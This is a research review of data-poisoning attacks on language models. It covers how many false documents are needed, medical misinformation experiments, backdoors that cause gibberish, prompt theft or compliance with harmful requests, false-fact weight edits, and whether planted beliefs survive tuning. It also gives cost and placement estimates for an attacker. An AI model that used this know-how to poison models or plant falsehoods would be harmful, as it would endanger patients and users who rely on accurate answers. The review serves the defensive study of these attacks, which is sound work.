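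The poison consisted of 40 texts, each repeated many times. The comments in the researchers' filtering tests averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the training texts were as long, 260,000 tokens would be about 5,200 texts, with each of the 40 repeated about 130 times. At the highest count, each would have been repeated about 26,000 times. This may be why the effect levels off, since another copy of the same text adds little that helps with a new question. A developer removing duplicates from a real corpus would also remove many of these copies.

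The number of poisoned documents also depends on their length. The same 260,000 tokens would fill about 155 documents as long as those Souly and colleagues used. To place 5,200 texts as separate comments, an attacker would have to try about 4 million randomly drawn pages at the 0.13% inclusion rate. The much-quoted medical result at 0.001% must also be converted from a percentage to a number of documents before it can be compared with 250 documents.

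Preferring Boeing to Airbus also differs from believing a false fact. The companies in each pair are famous, and web text contains praise for both. The unpoisoned models had almost no preference, so the poison had little to overcome. The experiment shows that a few hundred thousand tokens can shift a small model's preference when it starts near neutral, but not how many would reverse an answer supported by 20 documents, or by 20,000. The poison also worked without chat formatting. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, plain text without speaker labels moved the base models by 17.4 to 19.6 points.

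### A theory of poisoning by rate

The poison rate is a natural measure for a different question, which is how much poison harms a model's handling of ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights at various poison rates ε and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text,

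Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1

They found that Δ ≈ C εᵃ, where C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. Their poisons paired a trigger with either gibberish or a switch into French. They did not measure how well the triggers worked, so the theory concerns side effects of poisoning and does not predict how many documents a successful attack needs.

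The exponent a was generally not a whole number, which is surprising because it should be 2. A well-trained model is near a minimum of its error, where the slope is close to zero. If the poison moves the model a distance proportional to ε, the error should therefore rise in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the error depends smoothly on the poison rate. To explain the discrepancy, they propose that much of what a model learns comes from rare but influential examples.

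The analysis uses a simplified model in which each training example carries information about only one of many separate quantities. A cap τ limits the influence of any single example. A higher cap preserves more of the signal in rare true examples but also gives each poisoned example more influence, and the best cap balances these effects. The parameter q describes how quickly examples become rarer as their influence increases. Ignoring constants, the harm takes one of two forms.

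If each quantity has only a few clean examples, the harm is about τ^(−q) + ετ². It is smallest when the cap τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)), which makes the harm proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). If each quantity has many clean examples, the harm is about (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)². The best cap is then proportional to ε^(−1/q), which makes the harm proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 would reduce the harm tenfold when clean examples are scarce and a hundredfold when they are plentiful. When clean examples are scarce, a single poisoned example can dominate the quantity it hits because there are too few clean ones to outweigh it, and the poison rate determines only how many quantities are hit. When they are plentiful, every quantity receives some poison, but the clean examples dilute it.

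The two cases can be read as rare and common facts, although Halder and colleagues do not draw this analogy. This reading agrees with the linear memory, where the effect on a fact with few supporting documents depends on whether poison reaches that fact at all, and the overall poison rate is a poor guide to that. The theory matches simulations of the simplified model, but applying it to language models requires further assumptions. The researchers say that more experiments are needed at low poison rates, which an outside attacker could achieve.

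### What each account predicts for the two drug interactions

For the invented drug interactions, estimates of how much poison an attacker needs differ greatly depending on whether they are based on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of all the training data. Neither measure distinguishes the rare interaction from the common one, because neither includes the documents that support the true fact. The outcome may instead depend on the fraction of documents about the fact that are false.

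The table shows how many 1,000-token poisoned documents each account would require in a corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens. Each threshold comes from a different kind of experiment. The count threshold is 250 documents, from the gibberish backdoor experiment. The overall rate threshold is 0.001%, the lowest rate at which Graf and colleagues saw brand preferences move. The share threshold is 60%, at which models in Krestnikov's arithmetic experiments preferred a consistent false rule in 72% of comparisons.

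| What decides the outcome | Rare interaction (20 supporting documents) | Common interaction (20,000 supporting documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count | 250 | 250 |
| Share of the whole corpus | 74,000 | 74,000 |
| Share of documents about the fact | 30 | 30,000 |

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for real drugs. The first row is hard to believe for the common interaction because it implies that 250 false documents would outweigh 20,000 true ones. The last row is hard to believe for the rare interaction because the 30 documents would be about 250 billion tokens apart, and the effect of each one might fade before the model trained on the next.

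The first and last rows could both be partly right. An attacker would then need some minimum number of documents for the model to learn the false version, and also enough to outweigh the true ones. The minimum would be the harder condition to meet for rare facts, and outweighing the true documents would be harder for common ones. The formula for the linear memory behaves this way. With an invented value of 1% for c and 250 poisoned documents, the false answer ends with a strength of 0.92 if the fact has no supporting documents. If it has 20, the false answer ends at 0.86 and the true one at only 0.07. With 20,000, the false answer ends at 0.01 and the true one at 0.99. Twenty true documents would therefore barely protect a fact, and the result from triggers would be a fair guide to poisoning it.

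The required share would probably be higher if the false documents contradicted one another. When Krestnikov gave models with 86 million weights four different random errors for each correct solution, the correct solution kept 36.1% of the probability, despite being only 20% of the solutions.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published pre-training runs that vary both the number of true documents and the number of false ones for the same fact. Souly and colleagues varied the number of false documents, but for a trigger that had no true version. Krestnikov varied the mixture of true and false documents in pre-training, but the corpus contained only arithmetic. Churina and colleagues varied the mixture for facts, but in continued pre-training on texts about only those facts. Neither of the last two studies tested material that was rare in the corpus it used, as long-tail facts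 are.

The experiment would be practical. Researchers could invent several hundred facts, so that they controlled every document about them, and give each one a true and a false version. Some facts would have no documents stating the true version, and others would have 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000. Within each group, the number of false documents could range from ten to several thousand. A single pre-training run could include all of these facts, as an earlier study inserted 2,048 invented facts into one corpus. Matched controls would replace the false documents with additional true ones. The researchers would count answers that gave the false version separately from other mistakes. Repeating the run with the same model and a much larger corpus would show whether the overall poison rate has any effect of its own.

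If only the number of false documents matters, the number needed would be the same in every group. If only their share matters, the number needed would rise in proportion to the number of supporting documents. If both matter, it would stay flat for rare facts and then start to rise. The point where it starts to rise would show how many supporting documents a fact needs before they protect it. Most of the medical facts that Yi and colleagues counted in PubMed are so rare that they would probably fall in the flat range, where a fixed number of false documents would be enough.

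## Experiments on medical knowledge

In the best-known experiment on false facts in pre-training data, Alber, Yang and colleagues trained language models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with false medical articles (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). Medical experts then checked the models' output for harmful statements. The attack used no trigger, so it was a form of belief manipulation. Other writers mostly cite the result at the lowest poison rate, 0.001% of the training tokens. That result concerns vaccines, which have an enormous literature, so it does not apply directly to rare facts.

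### Medical text in The Pile

The researchers worked with The Pile, a public training corpus, and chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology site TechSpot, they found more than 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of the corpus's documents. That averages more than 230,000 references per topic, but the distribution was uneven. In the paper's supplement, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, and the names of specific medications are among the rarest.

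Most of the references came from two collections of biomedical papers and abstracts, but Common Crawl also contributed a significant share. The researchers sorted The Pile's 22 parts by whether an outsider could have inserted false text at the time of collection. They classed seven as vulnerable, including Common Crawl, the code-sharing site GitHub and YouTube subtitles. They classed the other 15 as stable, usually because editors, peer reviewers or public bodies had checked the text.

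Wikipedia is in the stable group, but the researchers note that vandalism of its less popular articles may go undetected. Zhemao's invented Russian history, for example, stayed on the Chinese Wikipedia for up to ten years. Wikipedia therefore belongs closer to the vulnerable group for long-tail facts.

### 150,000 false articles

The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 50,000 false articles for each field, at less than $100 per field. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop them. The articles averaged 600 tokens, imitated medical research and contradicted accepted practice, for instance by exaggerating a treatment's uses or playing down its risks. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, mentions a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The researchers generated 5,000 articles for each attacked topic, which implies that they attacked ten topics in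 each field and left the other ten as controls.

The training software drew a set share of its text from the false articles instead of The Pile, so the articles never passed through a crawler or a filter. The experiment therefore tests what poison does once it is in the corpus, but not how much of it would get there.

In the first round, the researchers trained one clean baseline and six poisoned models, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 31.4 billion tokens. Each poisoned model targeted one of the three fields at a poisoning rate of 0.5% or 1%. The researchers attacked only models they had trained themselves, although NYU Langone's account suggests that they injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2.

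The 0.5% and 1% were shares of all training tokens. TechSpot describes them as shares of the text about the chosen topics, which would be a much smaller attack. At 0.5%, a model trained on about 157 million poisoned tokens. The 50,000 articles for one field contain about 30 million tokens, so the model trained on each article about five times, and at 1% about ten times.

The poison was also plentiful compared with the genuine text on the same topics. If all 60 topics were equally common, the ten attacked topics in a field would appear in about 0.75% of The Pile's documents. At a rate of 1%, there would be about as much false text on those topics as genuine text that mentions them. The comparison is rough because documents differ in length and many mention a topic only in passing.

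### Harm beyond the attacked topics

The researchers tested the models by having them complete short openings, such as a topic name followed by "treatment" or "risks". The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls the prompts adversarial, which does not fit such plain phrases. Medical experts reviewed 5,400 of the resulting passages, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a repost of a *New Scientist* article.

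Even at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the poisoned models produced more harmful text than the baseline. Some generated text dismissing the effectiveness of antidepressants and covid-19 vaccines. One false claim was that metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, could also treat asthma.

The poisoned models also wrote more harmful text about topics outside the attack, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that topics within a field overlap, so an article that misrepresents one brain operation may affect what a model writes about another. The models may also have learned to write unreliable medical text in general, since their training data repeated tens of thousands of false medical articles several times each.

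The study did not test a third possibility, that the articles' style did some of the damage. The baseline was trained only on The Pile, while the poisoned models were also trained on thousands of machine-written articles that sounded like confident research papers. A model with 1.3 billion weights has learned little medicine, and it might make more errors if it learned to imitate that style. A control model trained on accurate articles in the same style would have shown how much of the harm came from the false content. The style probably did not cause all of the harm, but it might have caused some of the increase on topics the attack did not target.

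This wider damage would not help an attacker who wanted to falsify one drug interaction, and it would make the poisoning easier to notice. The first round is therefore better evidence about large-scale medical misinformation than about an attack on a single fact.

### One million tokens about vaccines

The researchers then lowered the poison rate and focused on vaccines. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of part of an *Ars Technica* article, reports that more than 10% of answers were harmful at a poison rate of 0.01%, and more than 7% at 0.001%.

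The most-quoted result comes from a larger model, with 4 billion parameters and about 100 billion training tokens. Replacing one million of those tokens with 2,000 false articles, which cost $5 to generate, increased the model's harmful content by 4.8%.

That is eight times as many documents as the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor, and about two and a half times as many tokens. But the backdoor reliably made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, while the vaccine articles made harmful answers somewhat more common. Tangermann writes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* that the entire model becomes compromised, which greatly overstates the increase in harmful answers.

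Tangermann quotes the paper as reporting "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", which could mean a rise of 4.8 percentage points or a relative rise of 4.8%, for example from 20% of answers to 21%. The statistics strongly support the first reading. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a P value of 0.03836, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the poison had no effect. Reviewers would have had to read about 11,000 passages from each model to get that value for a relative rise from 20%, and more if the starting rate was lower, but the supplement describes a manual review of hundreds of passages.

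The P value also allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. In the study's tests of possible remedies, the researchers compared proportions with a one-tailed z-test, which looks for a change in one direction only. If they used the same test here, the standard error is

4.8 / 1.77 ≈ 2.7 percentage points

where 1.77 is the z value for P = 0.038. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.5 to 10 points. If they used a two-tailed test, it runs from about 0.3 to 9.3. The true effect could therefore be close to zero or about twice the headline figure.

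These intervals account only for variation in the passages the models wrote. A second model trained on the same data from a different random starting point might also give different results, as Hu and colleagues found with their backdoor. The result at 0.001% is suggestive but needs replication. The evidence for harm at 0.01% and above depends less on one borderline test.

Alber and colleagues also estimated the cost of attacking a much larger model, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as their own model, so they multiplied 2,000 articles by 20 and estimated that the attack would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the attack's success depends on the poison rate. If it depends on the poison count instead, 2,000 articles might still be enough.

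Getting the articles into the training data is also harder than writing them. To place 2,000 of them as comments on randomly chosen web pages, an attacker would have to try about 1.5 million pages, given the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated. The attacker could instead put the articles on their own websites, but a crawler would still have to find them and they would have to pass the filters.

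### Unchanged benchmark scores

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Together, the benchmarks contain about 6,500 questions from US medical licensing exams, Indian medical entrance exams, research abstracts and the medical parts of MMLU. The supplement also lists two tests of general language ability.

The models' low starting scores may be part of the explanation. Small base models usually do only slightly better than chance on medical exams, so even serious damage might hardly change their scores. A larger model that normally passes such exams could show a clearer drop after the same broad attack.

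The benchmarks would probably fail to detect an attack on one rare fact, regardless of the model's size. There may be no question about that fact, and one wrong answer among 6,500 would barely change the average. In this respect, the finding applies well to long-tail knowledge.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues, without experimental support, that exam questions mainly test recall and that a poisoned model's faulty logic is more likely to show when it works through a complicated case. This may be true of a model with widespread errors, but a model that has learned only one false drug interaction would reason normally about every patient who does not take both drugs. Alber and colleagues instead proposed checking a model's statements against a database of medical relationships.

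### No comparison by frequency

The first round nearly tested whether rare facts are easier to corrupt, since every attacked topic received the same number of false articles but the amount of genuine text about each one varied widely. If true documents protect a fact, the models should have become less reliable about obscure medications than about strokes. The supplement lists the frequency of each term, but neither it nor the abstract breaks down the harmful passages by frequency.

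The reviewers' judgements could provide that breakdown, but it would be noisy because the 5,400 passages amount to about 900 per model, divided among many topics. The medications also differ from the other topics in more than frequency, since reviewers may recognise harm more easily in a false dose or use than in a vague statement about depression.

Even a clear difference between the topics would be weak evidence about the rarest facts. The medications were rare only relative to the other topics on a list that averaged more than 230,000 references per topic. By contrast, PubMed has fewer than ten relevant papers for most of the medical facts that Yi and colleagues counted. The supplement's counts are also of terms, not facts, and a fact about a common term can be rare.

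The measure of success is also a problem. Each article could contain a different falsehood, and reviewers judged whether a passage was harmful, not whether it repeated a particular claim. The study therefore had no specific injected answer and did not directly test whether the model had learned one. In Krestnikov's experiments, a consistent false rule had much more effect than varied errors, so an attacker who repeated one claim might need fewer documents than these results suggest, but this would need to be tested on medical facts.

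There is a good argument that the vaccine result would be stronger for a rare fact, though this is uncertain. The 2,000 false articles competed with a large genuine literature, while the same number of articles about a rare drug interaction would face very little competition. Forgetting between articles would also hardly matter, because they were only about 50 million tokens apart, far below every threshold Chang and colleagues estimated for invented facts.

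False claims about vaccines were common on the web long before the vaccine experiment. The baseline model had probably learned some of them from The Pile, and the poison may have strengthened them. Poison about an obscure drug interaction would have no such existing claims to strengthen. The experiment also measured a small shift on a broad subject, whereas an attacker who wants a model to reliably state one falsehood needs a much larger shift on a much narrower subject.

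### False answers in fine-tuning data

Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried two attacks on BioGPT, a small medical model that others had already trained. They tried the same attacks on a second version, which they had made by fine-tuning BioGPT on 65,000 anonymised notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic.

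The first attack instruction-tuned the models on answers that GPT-3.5 had written to include an unsuitable treatment. For instance, the correct answer to a question about diarrhoea was loperamide, a standard remedy. A poisoned model instead recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy, and gave a fluent but false explanation of how it would help. The second attack edited the weights directly with ROME.

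The instruction-tuning attack is belief manipulation rather than a backdoor, because the user does not need to type the inserted terms. Das and colleagues call them "trigger words", but the terms appear in the model's answers. The researchers measured success by counting how often the chosen term appeared in the answers, and found it much more often after this attack than in the clean models. This measure is generous because an answer that lists mesna alongside a correct drug counts the same as one that recommends mesna alone.

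The researchers conclude that the poisoned answers are extremely hard to distinguish from clean ones by standard measures. Their results support this more for fluency than for content. In the model version fine-tuned on patient notes, a score for word overlap with reference answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73 after the instruction-tuning attack and to 0.31 after the weight edits.

They also write that an attacker could poison a model simply by putting false data in the public domain, but their experiment does not test this. They put the poisoned examples directly into a small fine-tuning set, in the same question-and-answer form as the test. False data on a web page would have to be crawled, get through filtering, and still affect the model after the rest of pre-training. The study is better evidence of the risk to hospitals, which may well fine-tune an existing model on data that someone inside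 or outside the organisation has altered.

### False facts written into the weights

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) edited model weights for their main attack instead of using poisoned documents. They changed about 1.1% of a model's weights, all in a single layer, to insert one false association at a time, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar instead of high. They tested 1,025 false statements on models with 6 to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3 and the medical model Meditron.

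After the edits, the models gave the false completion a much higher probability and the true one a lower probability, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. Perplexity on other text did not change. In a separate test, the researchers wrote false statements related to 1,048 medical licensing questions, and the edited Llama 3 changed its answer on 36.0% of the questions. The 36.0% includes any change of answer, so it does not measure how often the model chose the answer the attacker wanted.

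The mathematics shows why these results cannot be converted into a number of documents. In the linear memory described earlier, a training example closes only a fraction of the gap between the layer's current output Wk and the false value v. Han and colleagues instead calculate

ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C is a covariance matrix that describes how keys vary and helps to limit the effect on other facts. Multiplying both sides by k gives

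ΔW k = v − Wk

The edit closes the whole gap in one step. This formula is the same whether the model learned the true fact from 20 documents or 20,000, and regardless of how often a false page would have appeared during training.

Han and colleagues describe their method as distinct from data poisoning. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on the false statements, as a stand-in for poisoned data, and this was less effective and disturbed unrelated facts more. But they fine-tuned finished models, without the billions of tokens of other text that surround a poisoned document in pre-training, so the comparison is only between two ways of altering a finished model. Their results do show that a model can hold a single false medical fact while its general performance stays the same, which the broader attack by Alber and colleagues could not establish.

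## Whether the false fact survives later training

The medical experiments tested models soon after the poisoning, but developers keep training a model long after it has processed any particular document. They continue pre-training on other text, then do instruction tuning, and then use preference training to change which replies the model tends to give. A false fact reaches users only if it survives all of these stages.

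### More training on unrelated text

Tian and Rizoiu tested the first of these stages with false capitals. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 1,000 false statements about each chosen country, alongside 465 true ones. They then trained it for another 2,048 updates on geography statements that left those countries out. Before this second round of training, the model began its answer with the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts, and afterwards it did so on 146. The number rose in all three runs. Training on other capitals may have just made the model more likely to begin an answer with a city, but there was no sign that the falsehood had weakened. In single runs with larger models, a Llama model with 8 billion weights still gave the false capital in 11 of 12 test sentences after training on unrelated text, and a Gemma model with 9 billion did so in all 12. Training on true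 statements, by contrast, removed the false capital.

Those models received a lot of poison and then very little further training, about 2 million tokens in the Qwen runs. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied nearly the reverse in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, inserting 7,814 documents, most of them only once. They compared the result with the official run, which used the same data apart from the insertions. The inserted documents were mostly genuine papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts, so the study measures how long traces of any text last in a model, not how long the model repeats a falsehood.

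For documents that the model had not processed before, one exposure made each token about 2% more probable by the end of training, on average. Much of the initial gain had disappeared by then:

| Further training since the document | Share of the peak gain that remained |
|---|---|
| 2–4 billion tokens | 68% |
| 8–13 billion tokens | 39% |
| 25–34 billion tokens | 19% |

The true losses were probably larger, because the researchers took their first measurement about a billion tokens after each document, when some of the gain would already have been lost.

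A document's position in the run hardly affected the gain that remained at the end of training. Documents from the first sixth of the run kept only 21% of their peak gain, while those from the last sixth kept 82%. But the early documents' peak was about four times as high, because the learning rate fell steadily to zero during the run. This result depends on the learning-rate schedule, and the models that Wei and colleagues trained did not retain early material.

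The trace grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and after 32 copies each token was about twice as probable as in the comparison model. Fifty poisoned documents that agree with one another could therefore leave a substantial trace, although the 32 copies were identical and much closer together than they would be in a full pre-training corpus.

A model may also retain a trace of a fact in its weights without showing it in its answers. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* describes models that learned a series of facts one after another. When a model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact, the statement of that fact still kept about 69% of the log-probability gain from its original training. In about two thirds of these failures, the model gave the most recently learned fact instead. A false fact could likewise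 stop appearing in answers to direct questions but remain in the weights.

### Absurd facts outlast ordinary ones

Models retain some statements longer than others. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of text by adding them to the fine-tuning data of PaLM, a Google model with 8 billion weights. The first kind contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. The second, which the researchers call "mundane", used the same unusual words in sensible sentences. The third was text of the first kind with its words jumbled.

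The researchers tested five absurd facts, each with at least 200 rewordings. They inserted one fact at a time, then continued fine-tuning on ordinary requests and replies, and measured how often the model predicted the text's four to six keywords. Accuracy on the absurd facts fell quickly at first and then levelled off. After only ten presentations of a fact, the model could still predict some of the keywords 10,000 steps later. Accuracy fell much faster on the mundane and jumbled versions. Absurd facts also persisted in PaLM models with 128 million to 24 billion parameters and in a small Gemma model.

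The linear memory suggests part of the reason. An absurd statement is far from what the model predicts, so it produces a large correction. But jumbled text is just as hard to predict, so surprise can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a fact also has to be coherent for its many rewordings to reinforce one another.

Sun and colleagues also found that training on the absurd facts and ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.003 (1 would mean the same direction), so later training did little to undo the earlier change. But any two unrelated changes to billions of weights are likely to be nearly perpendicular. The low similarity therefore helps explain why a fact can last, but not why absurd facts last longer than mundane ones.

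These results are evidence against the idea that poison about rare facts lasts longest. The statement that two seldom-used drugs are safe together contradicts nothing widely known, and its wording is typical of a medical text. On the researchers' scale, it is closer to the mundane sentences, which faded. Churina and colleagues saw larger shifts in frequently mentioned facts, which is also evidence against the idea.

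The objection is weaker than it first appears, though. The mundane texts were ordinary sentences, such as one about sheep on a farm, not plausible falsehoods about obscure subjects. The later training was also short. Most runs used two examples per step, so 10,000 steps covered only 20,000 examples. These were general requests that would seldom have contradicted the absurd claims. In pre-training, a model that had learned a falsehood about a famous subject would keep training on documents that state the truth. The experiment shows how long different texts last when nothing corrects them, but a rare falsehood's main advantage may be that later documents seldom correct it.

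### Instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues measured how much of a poisoned preference remains after instruction tuning. They tuned their brand-preference models with two passes over the chat and safety parts of Dolci, an open collection of example requests and replies. The tuning data contained no poison.

The poison came in three formats. One labelled the speakers as user and assistant, another labelled them Q and A, and the third had no labels. The table shows how many percentage points each model's preference had shifted from that of an unpoisoned model of the same size, at a poison rate of 0.1%.

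| Model size | Before tuning, speaker labels | After tuning, speaker labels | After tuning, Q and A | After tuning, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. With 60 test questions, 2.6 points is one or two answers. The unlabelled format, which looks most like ordinary web text, shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points, but none of that shift remained after tuning.

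Adding more poison did little to prevent this. In the largest model, a poison rate of 0.001% left a shift of 2.3 points after tuning, and a rate of 0.1% left almost the same shift.

Graf and colleagues do not establish why larger models lost more. A larger model may be better at separating the style of an assistant's replies from that of web text, so what it learned from web text would influence its replies less. This would also fit the format results, because labelled poison looks more like the tuned model's later conversations.

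### Preference training

Instruction tuning gives a model one good reply to imitate, whereas preference training gives it two replies to the same request and indicates which is better. Human raters or another model choose the better one. In the method that Zhang, Rando and colleagues used, direct preference optimisation (DPO), training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

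The request is x, the better reply is y⁺ and the worse one is y⁻. The model being trained assigns a reply probability π, and a copy frozen before this stage assigns it π₀. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one.

Preference training directly corrects a false fact only if some of the comparisons set a true statement of that fact against a false one. A comparison between a polite reply and a rude one gives the model no information about drug interactions. Comparisons that do address a fact can have a strong effect. In an experiment described in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data with false facts. The model then chose the false answer on 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it on 93% of open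 ones, while its score on a short version of MMLU hardly changed. Accurate comparisons could presumably correct a fact just as effectively, but only if raters compared answers about that fact and knew which one was true.

### Four attacks followed through both stages

Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether pre-training poison survives instruction tuning and preference training. They trained models with 604 million, 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million tokens) were poisoned. They then instruction-tuned the models on two datasets, one of helpful conversations and one of safe replies, and applied DPO using the same two sources.

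The researchers trained separate models for four kinds of attack. Three were backdoors:

- **Gibberish.** After a trigger, the model should produce random characters. The attack survived both stages, and some models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. It also survived at a poison rate of 0.001%.
- **Prompt theft.** After a trigger, the model should repeat the text it has been given, which could reveal a company's private instructions. In models with more than 1 billion weights, this revealed more than a handwritten request did in unpoisoned models.
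- **Harmful requests.** After a trigger, the model should comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones.

The models never reliably learned the behaviour in the third attack, even before tuning, so safety training had little to remove. An early version of the paper attributed the attack's failure to safety training overwriting the backdoor, but the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 withdraws that explanation.

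The fourth attack was belief manipulation. For the factual part, the researchers chose 50 pairs of things to compare on a factual measure, and always made the wrong answer the target. The targets included the claims that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar, that Europe is larger than Africa, that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest and that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. For the 50 product comparisons, they picked the target product at random.

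GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair and two replies to each question, one that agreed with the poison and one that contradicted it. The researchers trained the models on the agreeing replies to 40 of the questions and kept the other 10 questions for testing.

The score was the share of test questions on which the poisoned model gave the agreeing reply the higher probability, minus the same share for an unpoisoned model tuned the same way. It was positive for both facts and products, after instruction tuning and again after DPO. The paper shows the size of the effect only in charts, on a scale that runs to 25 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence that a falsehood learned in pre-training can survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. But the score compares only two replies, so it does not measure how often the models would state the falsehood on their own.

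None of the example targets concerns an obscure subject, but the direct comparisons may themselves be long-tail facts that a model normally works out from two better-known ones. Documents about Everest seldom mention Mont Blanc, and few pages compare a hippopotamus with an elephant. If so, few training documents may have directly contradicted the poison. This is a guess, because the researchers did not count supporting documents.

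### Why the two studies differ

Both sets of results could be right despite their apparent conflict. Zhang, Rando and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after tuning. They did not score the base models' beliefs, so no one can calculate how much of the effect tuning removed. Graf and colleagues measured the effect before and after tuning and found that most of it disappeared.

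Some difference in what remained still needs explaining, because a chart that runs to 25 points suggests at least some shifts were much larger than 2.6. Model size does not explain this difference. Larger models lost more in the study by Graf and colleagues, so a model with 7 billion weights should have kept very little, but beliefs in the other study remained shifted at every size.

The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference either. If all 100 comparisons shared the 100 million poison tokens equally, each received about a million. At a rate of 0.1%, the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained received 52 million tokens about a single pair of brands, yet much less of the effect seems to have survived.

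The poison's format probably contributes to its survival. Zhang, Rando and colleagues wrote all their poison as conversations in the chat formats of five existing assistants, though not in the format their own tuned models would use. In the largest models that Graf and colleagues tested, labelled poison survived only about three points better than unlabelled poison.

The difference in test questions may matter more. The factual test used ten new questions about whether Napoleon or Caesar was born first, all with the same answer as the 40 in training. Graf and colleagues tested whether praise for a brand carried over to other reasons for preferring it, such as safety or comfort, which requires the model to generalise. If a preference only just generalises in the base model, tuning could erase it more easily. The factual test is closer to an attack that plants a single false fact, and its result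 is less reassuring.

The remaining possible explanation is the tuning itself. The two studies used different datasets, and longer or more varied tuning should move the weights further from their pre-trained values. The simplest test would be to vary the amount of tuning for the same poisoned model, but neither study did this.

Neither study tested models with more than 7 billion weights or the much longer post-training that leading developers use, which can include several rounds of preference training and extensive reinforcement learning. Graf and colleagues did no preference training and tested no factual claims. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried lower poison rates only for the gibberish attack, so their results do not show whether a false belief planted by a few hundred documents would survive.

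### A complete tuning recipe

Banaei and colleagues came closer to a developer's full process, though at a small scale. They put their OLMo 2 model and the comparison model through the official post-training recipe of instruction tuning, DPO and two rounds of reinforcement learning on tasks, mainly mathematics, whose answers can be checked automatically. On average, a document's trace fell to 70% of its original strength after instruction tuning, rose to 90% after DPO and was at 89% after reinforcement learning.

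This seems to contradict the results for brand preferences, where a model of similar size kept only 14%. One likely reason is that Banaei and colleagues measured the probability of the original text without chat formatting, while Graf and colleagues compared replies in a conversation format. Tuning could leave the learned text largely intact in the weights but make it less likely to influence an assistant's answers. In that case, a different style of question or further training on ordinary text might bring the falsehood back, though none of these studies tested this.

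The traces of individual documents also changed a lot, which the average does not show. The strength of a document's trace before tuning correlated at only 0.32 with its strength at the end. Someone who planted thousands of falsehoods could expect many to leave a trace, but could not count on any particular one, such as a false drug interaction, to do so.

### How long a rare falsehood lasts

No study here tests whether a falsehood about an obscure fact, planted in a few dozen documents, survives the rest of pre-training and a full tuning process. Heavy poisoning with false facts about capitals survived a short period of unrelated training, while the effect of a single document mostly faded over tens of billions of tokens. Fifty documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens would be closer to the second case, unless several appeared near the end of training.

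A stronger argument is that later training would contain nothing to correct a rare falsehood. Suppose a developer resumes pre-training for another 50 billion tokens, drawn from the same mixture as the original 7.4 trillion. The common drug interaction in the invented example had 20,000 supporting documents in the original data, so the new text would contain about 135 that state the truth. The rare interaction had only 20, so the expected number is 0.14, with roughly a 13% chance of at least one. Instruction and preference datasets are far smaller and would probably never mention the rare interaction.

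Later training that rarely includes the true fact will therefore very likely not correct the false one. The model may still forget the false answer as it trains on unrelated text, then go back to guessing because it sees the true answer too rarely to learn it. The main exception is continued pre-training on a specialist collection, such as a corpus of medical papers, which could contain the case reports that state the true interaction at a much higher density than the web does.

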